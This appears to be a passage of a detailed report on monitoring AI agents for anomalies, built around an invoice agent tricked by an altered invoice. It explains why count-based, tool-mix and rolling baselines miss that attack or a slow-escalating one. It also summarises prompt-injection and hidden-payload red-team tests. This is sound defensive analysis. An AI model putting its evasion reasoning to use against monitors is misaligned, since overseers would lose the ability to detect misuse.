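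OWASP's deployment types are a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do. An agent that a company wrote to summarise public web pages is AT5, and so is one that can empty the company's bank account. An invoice agent that an accountant built on a low-code platform is only AT3, though it could also send the company's money to a thief. The governance levels partly compensate, since Level 2 requires human involvement in high-impact decisions and Level 3 tiers workflows by risk, but an operator who looked only at the deployment type could underestimate the danger. Infosecurity Magazine describes the range of deployments as extending to multi-agent systems, but none of the six types covers connected agents, so the search agent and the invoice agent would each be classified without the link between them.

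### The invoice agent's owner in both schemes

Suppose the company wrote the invoice agent itself. A named manager is responsible for it, and a written policy requires a person to approve any payment above $10,000. The logs contain request identifiers and tool names. Software raises and sorts alarms when a payment exceeds $20,000 or the agent makes more than 50 payments in a day, and an accountant reviews the payments once a month.

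This company's monitoring is at the Foundation tier in Anthropic's scheme. Its identity controls fall below Foundation if the agent logs in to the bank with a static API key (a permanent secret code that identifies a program), because Pomerium reports that such keys no longer count as an acceptable starting point. An overall tier would hide this difference, so the company should rate each area separately. Its target is probably Enterprise, since one compromise could cost it a lot of money.

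Under OWASP's model, the agent is AT5 and the company is roughly at Level 2. An altered invoice for $4,000 would still need no approval, and the accountant might not find it until weeks later, when the money could no longer be recovered. A formal policy and periodic reviews improve on a pilot without limits, but they do not satisfy the fourth premise, that alarms come early enough to act on.

OWASP's two remedies are real-time monitoring and reduced autonomy. Monitoring would require the company to record more data, build a baseline and pay people to respond. Reducing autonomy would mean restricting the agent to approved accounts and having a person handle any change. This is likely to be cheaper than monitoring, and it passes Anthropic's test, but it would not protect against an attacker who corrupted the register itself or got the agent to pay a real supplier twice.

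### Criticisms of the tiers

The main objection to both schemes is that a company can reach a high tier with controls that do not work. In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme imagines two organisations that rate themselves at OWASP's Level 3. One relies on the word of its own testing team, while the other had independent assessors attack its systems and published the evidence. Both fall in the same cell of the matrix, so Saleme proposes adding the type of evidence as a third dimension.

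The proposal draws on an evaluation of payment systems for agents, which sorts evidence into five classes. The weakest comes from reading documentation or inspecting the system without running it. The second comes from watching how the system responds to a request on entry, before any money moves, and the third from watching the payment settle. The two strongest come from replaying attacks and confirming that separate contexts stay isolated. Each class limits what a company may claim. For example, a company that has only seen a payment system reject an excessive request on entry cannot claim that the system enforces its limit when the money moves.

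Requiring independent evidence would expose an invoice agent's detector if it were backed only by a vendor's description. Saleme compares the idea to SOC 2, a common type of security audit, in which a Type I report describes how controls are designed and a Type II report tests whether they operated over a period. But a detector could operate throughout that period and miss every altered invoice, so the evidence also has to include attacks of the kind the detector is supposed to catch.

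A more sophisticated method also does not necessarily detect more. Suppose the company adds a simple rule at the Foundation tier that raises an alarm whenever the agent pays an account for the first time. The rule would catch the altered invoice. A machine-learning system at the Advanced tier that analysed only the order and timing of tool calls would probably miss it, because both are normal. However, the rule might produce many false alarms, because it would flag the first payment to every new supplier. To know which detector is better for it, the company would need to measure their detection and false-alarm rates, which the tiers do not provide.

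*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticises Anthropic's guide more directly, for having no named authors and no references. The essay finds several errors in the guide's account of zero trust. Anthropic traces the idea to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then skips to a 2020 NIST publication. It omits Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who formalised the principle of least privilege in 1975, and John Kindervag, who popularised the term "zero trust" in 2010. Anthropic also writes that US federal agencies must all adopt zero trust by 2027, but the government set different targets and dates for civilian agencies and the military. Even so, the essay calls the tiered controls competent and criticises only the lack of credit to the people who developed them.

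The missing evidence matters more than the historical mistakes, which have no bearing on whether a learned baseline catches compromised agents. Neither Pomerium nor Black & White Path, the two readers who describe the monitoring tiers in most detail, reports a recall or false positive rate for any of them. The progression from thresholds to statistics to machine learning plausibly describes growing technical effort, but a company cannot tell from it how many more attacks it would catch by moving up a tier. According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic offers the guide for companies' own evaluation and "not as legal, compliance, or security assurance".

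### Tiers as an order of investment

The best argument for maturity tiers is that they help companies decide what to build first, because some controls depend on others. Without a separate identity for each agent, investigators cannot tell which agent made a payment, and a monitor cannot build a baseline of each agent's normal behaviour. *Zero Trust for AI Agents* (Valenzuela, 2026), a checklist for the training organisation SANS, follows a similar order. It starts with an inventory of agents and restrictions on their privileges, and covers behavioural baselines and incident response later.

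There is also a case for simple guidance. John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of OWASP's GenAI Security Project, has described a "cognitive tax" on teams that receive one long document after another. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he wants teams to find their most advanced agents, start with the riskiest work, and decide whether to add controls or restrict the agents. Sprinto adds that a shared set of tiers helps security staff argue for funding before an incident makes it unavoidable. Sprinto sells compliance software and benefits from such spending, but a manager choosing among 50 recommendations still needs a way to rank them.

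Experience with zero trust for human users suggests that organisations find it hard to advance even with a good maturity model. Years after the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a four-stage model, Resilient Cyber judges that most organisations are still between the first two stages. It blames old systems, tight budgets and internal politics. Companies with these problems are now adding agents, and many may stay at the Foundation tier for a long time.

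The case for adopting the tiers in order is strongest at the lower tiers, where one control supplies what the next one needs. It is weaker at the higher tiers, because a company can try a machine-learning detector without first running a statistical one. A company can also test its existing controls before it reaches a high tier. Anthropic suggests that it run a few small, safe attacks from a public library and check which ones show up in its logs, which takes about an afternoon. Anthropic also advises companies to start measuring early how long anomalies go unnoticed and what share of alarms someone investigates.

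The invoice agent's owner could first replace the permanent bank key and restrict payments to approved accounts. The owner could then start recording tool arguments and send the agent a few altered invoices in a test environment to see whether any existing alarm goes off. A learned baseline would come later, once the records contain account numbers to learn from.

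## Defining normal behaviour for an agent

Once the invoice agent's records include account numbers, its owner can start to build a baseline of normal behaviour. The third premise of the case for anomaly detection is that an attack stands out from ordinary variation. That depends partly on the attack and partly on how the owner defines normal, because a payment that looks unusual against one baseline can look routine against another.

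### Choices in building a baseline

The owner has to decide whose behaviour to treat as one pattern. This unit could be one agent, a class of similar agents, the user an agent works for, or a type of task. For the invoice agent, it could also be a supplier. Suppose the agent's payments average $4,000, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of $3,000. A $9,000 invoice is 1.7 standard deviations above that average, which is unremarkable. But if the supplier's own invoices average $2,500 with a standard deviation of $250, the same invoice is 26 standard deviations above the supplier's average.

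A baseline for a narrow unit, such as a single supplier, is more sensitive but has less data. A supplier that bills monthly provides only 12 payments a year. Pooling several agents gives each one more history, but it also makes more behaviour look normal. With one baseline shared across a company's subsidiaries, an agent's first payment to an account would look familiar if another subsidiary already paid that account every week.

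Security teams cannot build a separate baseline for each short-lived agent. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team might see the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it. The baseline would have to describe the task or the type of agent instead.

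The owner also has to choose features, the aspects of behaviour that the monitor measures. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends different features for different agents, because generic thresholds cause either false alarms or missed attacks. For a customer-support agent, it suggests the volume of outgoing email and how often the agent retrieves records across customers. For a coding agent, it suggests the commands the agent runs and how often it commits code. For a data-analysis agent, it suggests the volume of queries. By the same logic, the invoice agent's owner might track the number of payments, their size and the accounts that receive them.

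How the monitor compares these features also matters. Suppose the invoice agent makes three calls in one session and four in another, because a purchase order lookup timed out and it tried again. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that measures based on exact matches treat a sequence with one inserted action as entirely different. Edit distance is less strict because it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The two sessions differ by one insertion, and the longer one has four calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

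### One changed account in two formulas

The simplest way to score a count is to measure its distance from the average in standard deviations:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is today's count, *μ* is the average of past counts and *σ* is their standard deviation. Suppose the invoice agent makes 40 payments on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5, and the monitor raises an alarm when *z* exceeds 3. If an attacker got the agent to make 20 extra payments in a day, *z* would be 4 and the alarm would go off. But the altered invoice redirects a payment the agent was going to make anyway, so the count stays at 40 and *z* is 0.

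A monitor can also compare the mix of tools an agent uses now with the mix it used before. One common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*), where *mᵢ* = (*pᵢ* + *qᵢ*)/2

*pᵢ* is tool *i*'s share of past calls and *qᵢ* is its share of recent calls. The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they share no tools. In an ordinary session, the invoice agent uses each of its three tools once, so each has a share of one third. If a hidden instruction made it read ten emails before the lookup and the payment, the shares would become 10/12, 1/12 and 1/12, and the divergence would be about 0.20. In the session with the altered invoice, each tool still has a share of one third, so the divergence is 0.

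Neither result is surprising, since neither formula used the account number. But adding it does not necessarily help. Suppose the company pays each of 40 suppliers once a day, and the monitor compares each account's share of payments instead of each tool's. On the day of the attack, one old account receives nothing and one new account receives a payment, so the divergence is 0.025. On a harmless day when two suppliers bill twice and two others don't bill at all, it is about 0.031. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the harmless day.

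Flagging the first payment to any account would catch the altered invoice and ignore the day when some suppliers billed twice. It would also flag a supplier's honest change of bank, and telling that apart from the attack requires other evidence, such as the content of the email.

### How much agents vary on identical tasks

Unlike the invoice agent so far, real agents behave differently from one ordinary session to the next. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The tools were simulated and always gave the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models.

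The order of tools was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 between two runs of the same task on the edit-distance measure above. The arguments were less stable, with an average similarity of 0.69. Yagubyan calculated this by dividing the number of field-value pairs that two matching calls shared by the number that appeared in either. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, argument similarity fell to 0.52.

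This is a problem for a monitor because the altered invoice changes only one of the payment call's three arguments. The ordinary and altered calls share two of four distinct pairs, so their similarity is 0.5. If the other two calls in the session match exactly, the session's average is about 0.83. By this measure, the attacked session is more similar to an ordinary one than two honest runs in Yagubyan's experiment typically were to each other.

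The comparison shows the danger of averaging over every argument, but monitoring the account field alone could still work. Much of the variation was in search queries, date formats and message wording, and differences in arguments did not predict whether a run succeeded. An account number copied from an invoice should vary much less than a search phrase. Newer models may also vary less than those tested, which were from 2024 and 2025. But Yagubyan repeated identical tasks, while a deployed agent receives new emails every day, which adds variation.

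Yagubyan also suggests a low-overhead form of monitoring that compares only the first two tool calls with a reference trace, because 60% of the first differences between runs appeared there. For the invoice agent, this would skip the third call, which contains the account number.

### Observation periods and rolling updates

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data to establish a baseline. Suggested measures include how often the agent picks each tool, how many rounds of reasoning it uses, how many tasks it completes and how often it passes a case to a person. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, then estimates an expected range for each measure, called an anomaly band, and can raise an alarm when the measure leaves it. The band adjusts to normal variation, so a busy Monday need not cause an alarm if Mondays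 are usually busy.

Two to four weeks is probably long enough to learn how many payments the invoice agent makes in a day, but too short to learn who the suppliers are. A four-week period would include only about 31% of suppliers that bill once every 13 weeks, and the rest would look new when their next invoices arrived. The owner could fix this by loading accounts from old payment records, but there are no such records for things like the agent's rounds of reasoning. Human users cause the same problem. According to Pogorelec, a healthcare security leader told Abnormal AI, a security company, that an authorised user might log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year.

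The owner also needs an update rule, because normal behaviour changes, or drifts, as the company adds tasks, tools and model versions. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look anomalous. It recommends rolling baselines, which drop old data as new data comes in, with a weekly window for agents in active development and a month or longer for stable ones. It also advises operators to plot anomalies alongside model and configuration changes, so that they can trace a shift to its cause.

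AWS distinguishes three types of drift in an agent, which are changes in its inputs, changes in the relationship between inputs and outputs, and falling output quality. For the invoice agent, these might be more foreign invoices, a new approval policy and more mistakes in reading amounts. Identifying the type of drift helps with repairs but does not show whether someone has compromised the agent, because an attacker could cause any of the three.

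### Goal-conditioned baselines in MI9

An agent with several jobs has several kinds of normal behaviour. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for controlling agents while they run, therefore proposes a drift detector with a separate baseline for each goal.

1. Adapters translate events from the agent's software into a common format. The events include tool calls, messages to people or other agents, and internal steps such as setting a goal or reading from memory.
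2. For each goal, the detector records how often each type of event and each tool appears, along with features of their order. These frequencies form the goal's baseline.
3. The detector compares a sliding window of recent behaviour with the baseline. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for events and tools. For continuous measures such as response time, it uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether the new ones tend to be higher or lower.
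4. Alarm thresholds adapt to how much each measure has varied in the past.
5. If the agent declares a new goal, the detector checks the declaration against the agent's behaviour and outside context, and adopts a new baseline only if they agree.
6. A departure from the baseline counts as a risk factor, and does not by itself prove a violation. If it persists, it can trigger closer monitoring, a review of permissions or a check by a person.

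In one of the paper's examples, an agent that monitors trading limits begins to raise fewer alerts while its stated goal stays the same. A single baseline for all the agent's work might miss this drop if the agent also had duties that normally produce fewer alerts.

Separate baselines would not help with the altered invoice, though. The agent's goal is still to pay suppliers, so the divergence from that goal's baseline is still 0. A different part of MI9, which enforces fixed rules on the order of events, might catch the attack. One example rule requires a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. The manager could then notice the new account, but a policy rule rather than anomaly detection would have prompted the check.

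The evaluation used 1,033 synthetic scenarios, of which 362 contained no attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote the scenarios and scored the governance logs, which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations. OpenTelemetry with Open Policy Agent, which checks actions against rules, detected 93.98%. LangSmith, a tracing product, detected 68.52% with the same rule checker.

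Wang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.0121%, but they divided false alarms by all detections instead of all benign sessions. Their figure is therefore the share of alarms that are false, and it is not comparable with the rates reported for other detectors. About 65% of their scenarios contained attacks, which helps keep this share low. It would rise in a company where attacks are rare.

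The evaluation also did not test drift detection separately. The closest result is that MI9 gave a signal at least one event before 67% of violations, but its fixed rules also contribute to those signals. The evidence therefore does not show how often goal-conditioned baselines would catch a compromised agent or flag a healthy one.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that live agents are more complex and less predictable than their synthetic ones, and that MI9 needs validation in production. MI9 also depends on thorough recording, so it can miss behaviour when an agent relies on services that hide their internal steps. Monitoring in real time requires extra computation. An attacker could also target MI9 itself, a problem Wang and colleagues leave for future work.

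### New agents, new models and slow attacks

A new agent has no history, so MI9 borrows a baseline from agents with similar goals where possible. Otherwise, it starts with conservative thresholds and refines them as data accumulates, relying on more general anomaly detection in the meantime. A borrowed baseline could show the usual order of the invoice agent's tool calls, but not which accounts the company's suppliers use. An attack could also occur during the observation period. If the agent pays an altered invoice in its second week, the attacker's account becomes part of the baseline, and later payments to it look normal.

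An update to the underlying model can immediately make a good baseline obsolete. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all removed the test functions from Rust code they were given, while Opus 4.6 preserved all 28. A monitor that tracked how many tests a coding agent deletes would have recorded a sudden change in behaviour after the upgrade, although no attacker was involved.

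In that case, the operator at least knows when the upgrade happens. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers also change a model's weights or safety policies without changing the address customers use to reach it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) documents one apparent case. Its main measure of how evaluators influence agents averaged 1.176 across eight runs in May 2026. In June, all eight runs gave 0 with the same procedure and the same version of GPT-4o. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update because it found no other plausible explanation, but acknowledges that one case does not establish a general rule.

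An operator can't recognise a change like this without knowing how much the model varied before. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) argues for first measuring variation between identical runs, so that real changes can be told from noise. The noise can be considerable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

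An operator can also test an update directly by giving the old and new versions the same requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the outcome changes, where outcomes might include answering, refusing, escalating or authorising an action. If the invoice agent's owner replayed 200 old invoices and six had different outcomes, the share would be 3%, and the owner could inspect those six. However, *RADE* notes that this measure misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, it would miss a new version paying the right supplier at the wrong account, because both versions would have authorised a payment.

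After a major update, the owner may have to collect a new baseline. With four updates a year and three weeks of observation after each, the agent would have no settled baseline for 12 weeks, or 23% of the year. An attack just after an update could also be harder to notice among the many harmless anomalies the update caused.

An attacker who moves slowly can exploit the rolling updates that keep a baseline current. Suppose the attacker has the invoice agent make two extra payments a day in the first week, four in the second, and so on. With the earlier average of 40 and standard deviation of 5, a frozen baseline would raise an alarm in the eighth week, when 16 extra payments give a *z* of 3.2. A rolling baseline that covers only the previous week compares each day with an average two payments lower. If the standard deviation stays at 5, the average *z* never exceeds 0.4, however large the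 theft becomes. With a four-week window, *z* levels off at about 1.

Keeping both a frozen and a rolling baseline would expose this attack, but the frozen one would also raise a false alarm if the company took on more suppliers. Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in finance, where a trading agent's strategy may gradually become more aggressive and the change may look like natural evolution until it causes large losses. The altered invoice attack doesn't depend on gradual change, because it succeeds with one payment.

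### The Abnormal AI survey

Many security teams report that they have not solved these problems. In November 2026, Abnormal AI published a survey of security professionals in its *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report*. More than 81% of respondents said their organisations rely on behavioural anomaly detection to a major or extensive degree, according to Pogorelec. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. Pogorelec reports that nearly half rated their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining such baselines, while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective.

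These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the 81% figure covers anomaly detection in general, including the monitoring of employees' logins. While 76.2% of respondents maintain baselines for logins, only about half do so for AI agents. Many of those who rated their organisations "not at all effective" may therefore never have tried to build a baseline for an agent, so the 46% may partly reflect how new the practice is.

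Abnormal AI also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells software that builds a baseline for each AI tool and agent and flags departures from it, and a month before the survey it added a product called AI Agent Security (Lagonsin, 2026, *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products*). A finding that customers struggle with baselines helps to sell both. The percentages are also difficult to generalise without knowing how many people answered and how the company recruited them. They reflect how effective respondents believe their organisations are, which may differ from how many attacks their monitors would catch.

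Pogorelec also reports from the survey that investigating unusual activity after an alarm can take hours, partly because a security team may need to find out what the agent's task was, whose permissions it used and whether the action fitted the task. For the invoice agent, the team would need to find the email, the purchase order and the supplier's previous account.

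## How detectors score departures from normal

Counting payments or comparing the mix of tools does not reveal the altered invoice. Researchers and vendors have built detectors that use more of the trace, including the order of calls and the values passed between them, and one detector reads the model's internal calculations. Some learn only from normal sessions, which is anomaly detection in the strict sense. Others learn from labelled examples or apply hand-written rules, and this difference in method affects which attacks a detector can find.

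### How TraceAegis learns normal sessions

In *TRACEAEGIS* (2025), Liu, Ruan and colleagues present a detector that learns from an agent's normal sessions and flags new ones that break the pattern. A gateway supplies it with each tool call's arguments, result and position in the sequence. It does not use the agent's prompts or reasoning, which operators often cannot obtain because they are confidential.

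Their main example is an agent that directs patients to clinic departments. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, passes the patient's symptoms to a triage tool, and then fetches a checklist from each department the tool recommends. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. There are 18 departments, so patients who need exactly two could produce 306 sequences (18 × 17). A detector that memorised whole sequences would have to record all 306 before it could treat them all as normal.

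TraceAegis avoids this by giving each tool a level. The level starts as the tool's earliest position in any normal session, and an algorithm then adjusts the levels until they fit all the recorded sessions. The keyword tool ends up on level 1, the triage tool on level 2 and the departments on level 3. TraceAegis treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then splits each session into what Liu and colleagues call execution units, short paths that take one tool from each level. The visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one ending in each department. Eighteen units are enough to cover every combination of departments.

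Next, a language model turns each unit into a rule that links conditions to an outcome. If knee pain led to an orthopaedic referral in one session and arm pain did so in another, the model merges them into one rule that lists both symptoms as grounds for referral. Its instructions are to keep conditions that appear in most of the sessions and to drop outliers.

TraceAegis splits a new session in the same way and runs two checks on it. The structural check flags the session if it contains a unit that never occurred in a normal session. If every unit is familiar, a language model runs a semantic check, comparing the session's conditions with those in the learned rule. Suppose the agent refers a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The session would pass the structural check because the agent has sent other patients there, but it would fail the semantic check because back pain is not a usual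 reason for a psychiatric referral. TraceAegis outputs a verdict of normal or abnormal, so the operator has no threshold to adjust if there are too many false alarms.

The levels suit agents with a fixed workflow, like the two that Liu and colleagues simulated, better than agents that sometimes go back a step. If the invoice agent rereads an email after looking up the purchase order in just one baseline session, the published algorithm puts the email tool and the lookup tool on the same level. The split then produces a unit that goes straight from the email to the payment, so the structural check would accept a later session in which the agent skipped the purchase order. By design, new data can add learned relationships but never remove them, so the owner would have to rebuild the baseline without that session to restore the check.

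### How Liu and colleagues made abnormal traces

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on a procurement agent for a car manufacturer, with 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for each. The procurement agent resembles the invoice agent. It finds the division responsible for an item, classifies the budget as small or large, chooses a purchasing method and submits the request. Its benign traces average nine calls, compared with fewer than five for the clinic agent.

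Half of the abnormal traces contain sequences that do not occur in normal use. To produce these traces, the researchers gave the agents tasks outside their purpose, such as searching a disk for sensitive files, or had tools return hostile instructions to ignore the previous command and carry out another.

The other half follow a familiar sequence but contain an error in meaning. For the clinic agent, the researchers made the triage tool recommend the wrong department, such as psychiatry for back pain. For the procurement agent, they put the error in the user's request. In one case, the user asked for a supplier audit, which is a service, but told the agent to go to the equipment division.

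Many of these traces do not show a compromise, because a broken triage tool or a confused employee could cause the same errors. The benchmark therefore measures how well TraceAegis finds departures from normal and provides only indirect evidence of how well it detects attacks.

### What TraceAegis caught

TraceAegis can use different language models for its rules and comparisons, and its performance depends heavily on the model. The table shows its results with the two best and the weakest of the five models that Liu and colleagues tried. The false positive rates follow from the published precision and accuracy, which imply that each test included 300 benign traces.

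| Model inside TraceAegis | Clinic: recall | Clinic: false positive rate | Procurement: recall | Procurement: false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

In the procurement test, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model. Of the 150 familiar sequences, which are more like the altered invoice, it caught 130 with either of the two best models and only 64 with Gemma.

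The learned rules still made a large difference to detection. Without them, GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of the 150 familiar sequences and DeepSeek-V3 caught 84. The rules also increased false alarms, from about 12 of the 300 benign procurement traces with DeepSeek-V3 alone to about 21 when it was used inside TraceAegis.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the levels, recall on the clinic agent fell from 97% to 58% with GPT-OSS-120B, and accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing when half the traces are abnormal. One of the resulting rules mixed up visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology, and left the oncology visit out of part of its conditions. Removing the conditions lowered recall less, to 92%.

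They also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's production agent for finding software vulnerabilities, while an internal team attacked the agent in an authorised sandbox. The attackers hid a payload in a configuration file the agent would fetch. In one variant, the payload made the agent write its report before verifying the results. In another, it replaced a link to some code with a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attacks on the agent's sequence of steps, or 94%. This is better evidence about compromises than the benchmark, because the attackers influenced the agent from outside. But Liu and colleagues do not report how many ordinary sessions TraceAegis flagged at the company, so it is unclear whether staff could have coped with the alarms.

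### The altered invoice in TraceAegis

The altered invoice passes the structural check because the calls come in the usual order. The account number is an argument of the payment call, so the semantic check has access to it but would probably miss the change for two reasons.

TraceAegis groups sessions by their sequence of tools, and every session of the invoice agent has the same sequence. One rule therefore covers the payments to all 40 suppliers. No single account number appears in most of these sessions, so the language model may drop account numbers from the rule as outliers.

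Even if the account numbers are kept, the comparison is lenient. Under its prompt, two sets of conditions match if at least one item in each is similar, and extra or missing items are allowed. If the conditions for the payment call were the supplier, the amount and the account, a familiar supplier's name would be enough for a match, whichever account received the money.

The invoice agent's owner could instead keep a separate rule for each supplier and require the account number to match exactly. That would catch the attack, but it would work much like a list of approved accounts built automatically from past payments.

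### Classifiers trained on faulty sessions

A developer can also train a detector on sessions with known faults. *TrajAD* (2026) does this with a language model that reads an agent's trajectory, meaning the steps the agent has taken so far. The model classifies the trajectory as normal or anomalous and identifies the faulty step by number, so staff can begin an investigation there instead of reading the whole trace.

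The training examples come from the TrajBench dataset. To make an anomaly, the researchers changed one step of a trajectory, then had the rest continue from the altered context. Each anomaly could therefore be labelled with the step they had changed. In the three types of anomaly, the agent fails at its task, works inefficiently, or continues without good reason.

TrajAD runs inside the agent's loop and interrupts the agent when it detects an anomaly, so it could stop a payment if it ran before the payment call went out. However, each check requires a language model to read the history so far. If TrajAD ran after every step, it would read six steps in total for a three-step session (1 + 2 + 3) and 1,275 for a 50-step session, although caching could reduce the computation.

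The altered invoice resembles none of the three types, because the agent completes its task efficiently and stops at the right time. TrajAD might still detect that the instruction to use a new account came from an email, but its training anomalies are mistakes by the agent, so they do little to train it to treat an email as suspicious.

Other classifiers work with summary features of a trace instead of its full text. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) reviews earlier detectors, including one that used 16 such features and detected up to 98% of its targets. Another was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces but flagged 66.7% of benign data as attacks. At that rate, two in three of the invoice agent's ordinary payments would raise an alarm, so the detector would be useless even if it caught every altered invoice.

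### SentinelAgent and the execution graph

SentinelAgent monitors systems with several agents by having a language model oversee an execution graph, which maps the actions taken during a task and the connections between them. According to Zavrak, it needs no labelled examples but requires a model call at detection time. Liu and colleagues count it among the methods that rely on predefined policies, which they argue makes it less able to detect unfamiliar attacks. Zavrak's review gives results for TraceAegis and MindGuard, but none for SentinelAgent.

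A graph is most useful when an attack crosses from one agent to another. In the earlier example, where the search agent passed a note to the invoice agent, a graph covering both agents could link the payment to the hostile web page. The overseeing model could then detect that the account number came from a public website.

The graph adds less when there is only one agent. It would show an email leading to a payment, which happens every day. To flag the session, the overseeing model would need the supplier's previous account details, or a policy that someone must confirm any change of bank details by phone. With that policy, it could flag the session because the graph contained no confirmation. If the overseeing model also reads the attacker's email, the email could mislead it as it misled the agent.

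### MindGuard and attention weights

When a language model produces a word, it gives different weights to different parts of the text it has read. These attention weights are a rough guide to what influenced the word. MindGuard uses them to build a graph of the inputs behind each of the agent's decisions, and checks the graph for signs of tool poisoning. For example, a weather tool's description should not influence the arguments of a payment. If the weights suggest that it did, an attacker may have hidden an instruction in the description.

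Zavrak reports that MindGuard achieved an average precision of 94–99%. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks attacks above benign sessions. It is the mean of the precision calculated at each attack, going down the ranking from the highest score. In the AUROC example, the attacked sessions scored 0.9 and 0.4 and the benign ones scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Precision is 1 at the higher-scoring attack and 2/3 at the other, so the average precision is about 0.83.

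That happens to equal the AUROC, but average precision also depends on how common attacks are. With ten benign sessions at each benign score, the AUROC would stay at 0.83 but the average precision would fall to 0.58. MindGuard's result would therefore probably be lower in a company where attacks were rarer than in the test.

MindGuard needs access to the model's attention weights. Many companies can't use it because they rent a model over the internet, which usually doesn't give them that access, rather than running their own copy of an open model. Zavrak also lists MindGuard as a supervised method that requires labels.

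If the agent always copies the supplier's account number from the emailed invoice, the payment depends on the email in both honest and attacked sessions, so attention weights would not reveal the altered invoice. If the number normally comes from the purchase order, an attacked payment would depend on the email instead, and the graph could show the difference. But a simpler program could also catch that attack by checking whether the account number in the payment appears in the purchase order. This check would work with any model and need no training.

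### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google has built a commercial system that combines statistics with a language model's judgement. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers.

1. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models scan the traffic for outliers, which reduces the number of sessions that need closer analysis.
2. A reasoning model examines the flagged sessions, decides whether each one is a threat and explains why.
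3. A further analysis examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters within the conversation.

*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system was in private preview in September 2026. Each finding comes with a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. Pogorelec gives the example of an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent repeatedly calls the same tool until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. Nothing fails and the agent breaks no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. The user could be a competitor copying the catalogue or an employee doing a stocktake, so correctly detecting the anomaly would not prove a compromise.

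Layering detectors saves money but limits recall. Suppose the statistical filter performs like the hypothetical monitor described earlier, which flagged 16 of 20 attacked sessions and 49 of 980 benign ones. The reasoning model then processes 65 sessions instead of 1,000. If it confirms 14 of the attacks and wrongly confirms five benign sessions, precision rises from 25% to 74% and recall falls from 80% to 70%. Improving the reasoning model can't raise recall above 80%, because the filter doesn't pass on the four attacks it missed.

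The altered invoice could easily be one of those four, since its session has an ordinary length and set of tools. If it did reach the reasoning model, the model might detect the attack from the wording of the email. The parameter history might not help, because it covers only the current conversation and the supplier's previous payments took place in others. Google also analyses sessions asynchronously to avoid slowing the agent down, so the payment may already have gone through.

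The system requires operators to use Google's runtime and development kit and to record the text of prompts and responses. Recording this text could conflict with OWASP's draft monitoring chapter, so an operator who wanted to use the system and follow the chapter would need users' consent and a documented legal basis before switching the system on.

Google Cloud's overview gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. Customers may eventually be able to measure some of this themselves. Achuth Narayan Rajagopal, an engineer at Google, told developers that the company is working on custom detectors, which users will write in a mix of ordinary language and fixed rules and check against past traffic. If such a detector had access to earlier payments, the invoice agent's owner could use it to flag any payment to an account the supplier had not used before.

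Google sells a separate product that detects known attack behaviour. It looks for connections to known malicious addresses and for reverse shells, which let an attacker send commands to a machine from outside, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* also lists attempts to find passwords and private keys, and the use of programs that hide data inside innocent-looking files. The invoice agent does none of these things when it pays the wrong account.

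### Cisco's Project Quarry

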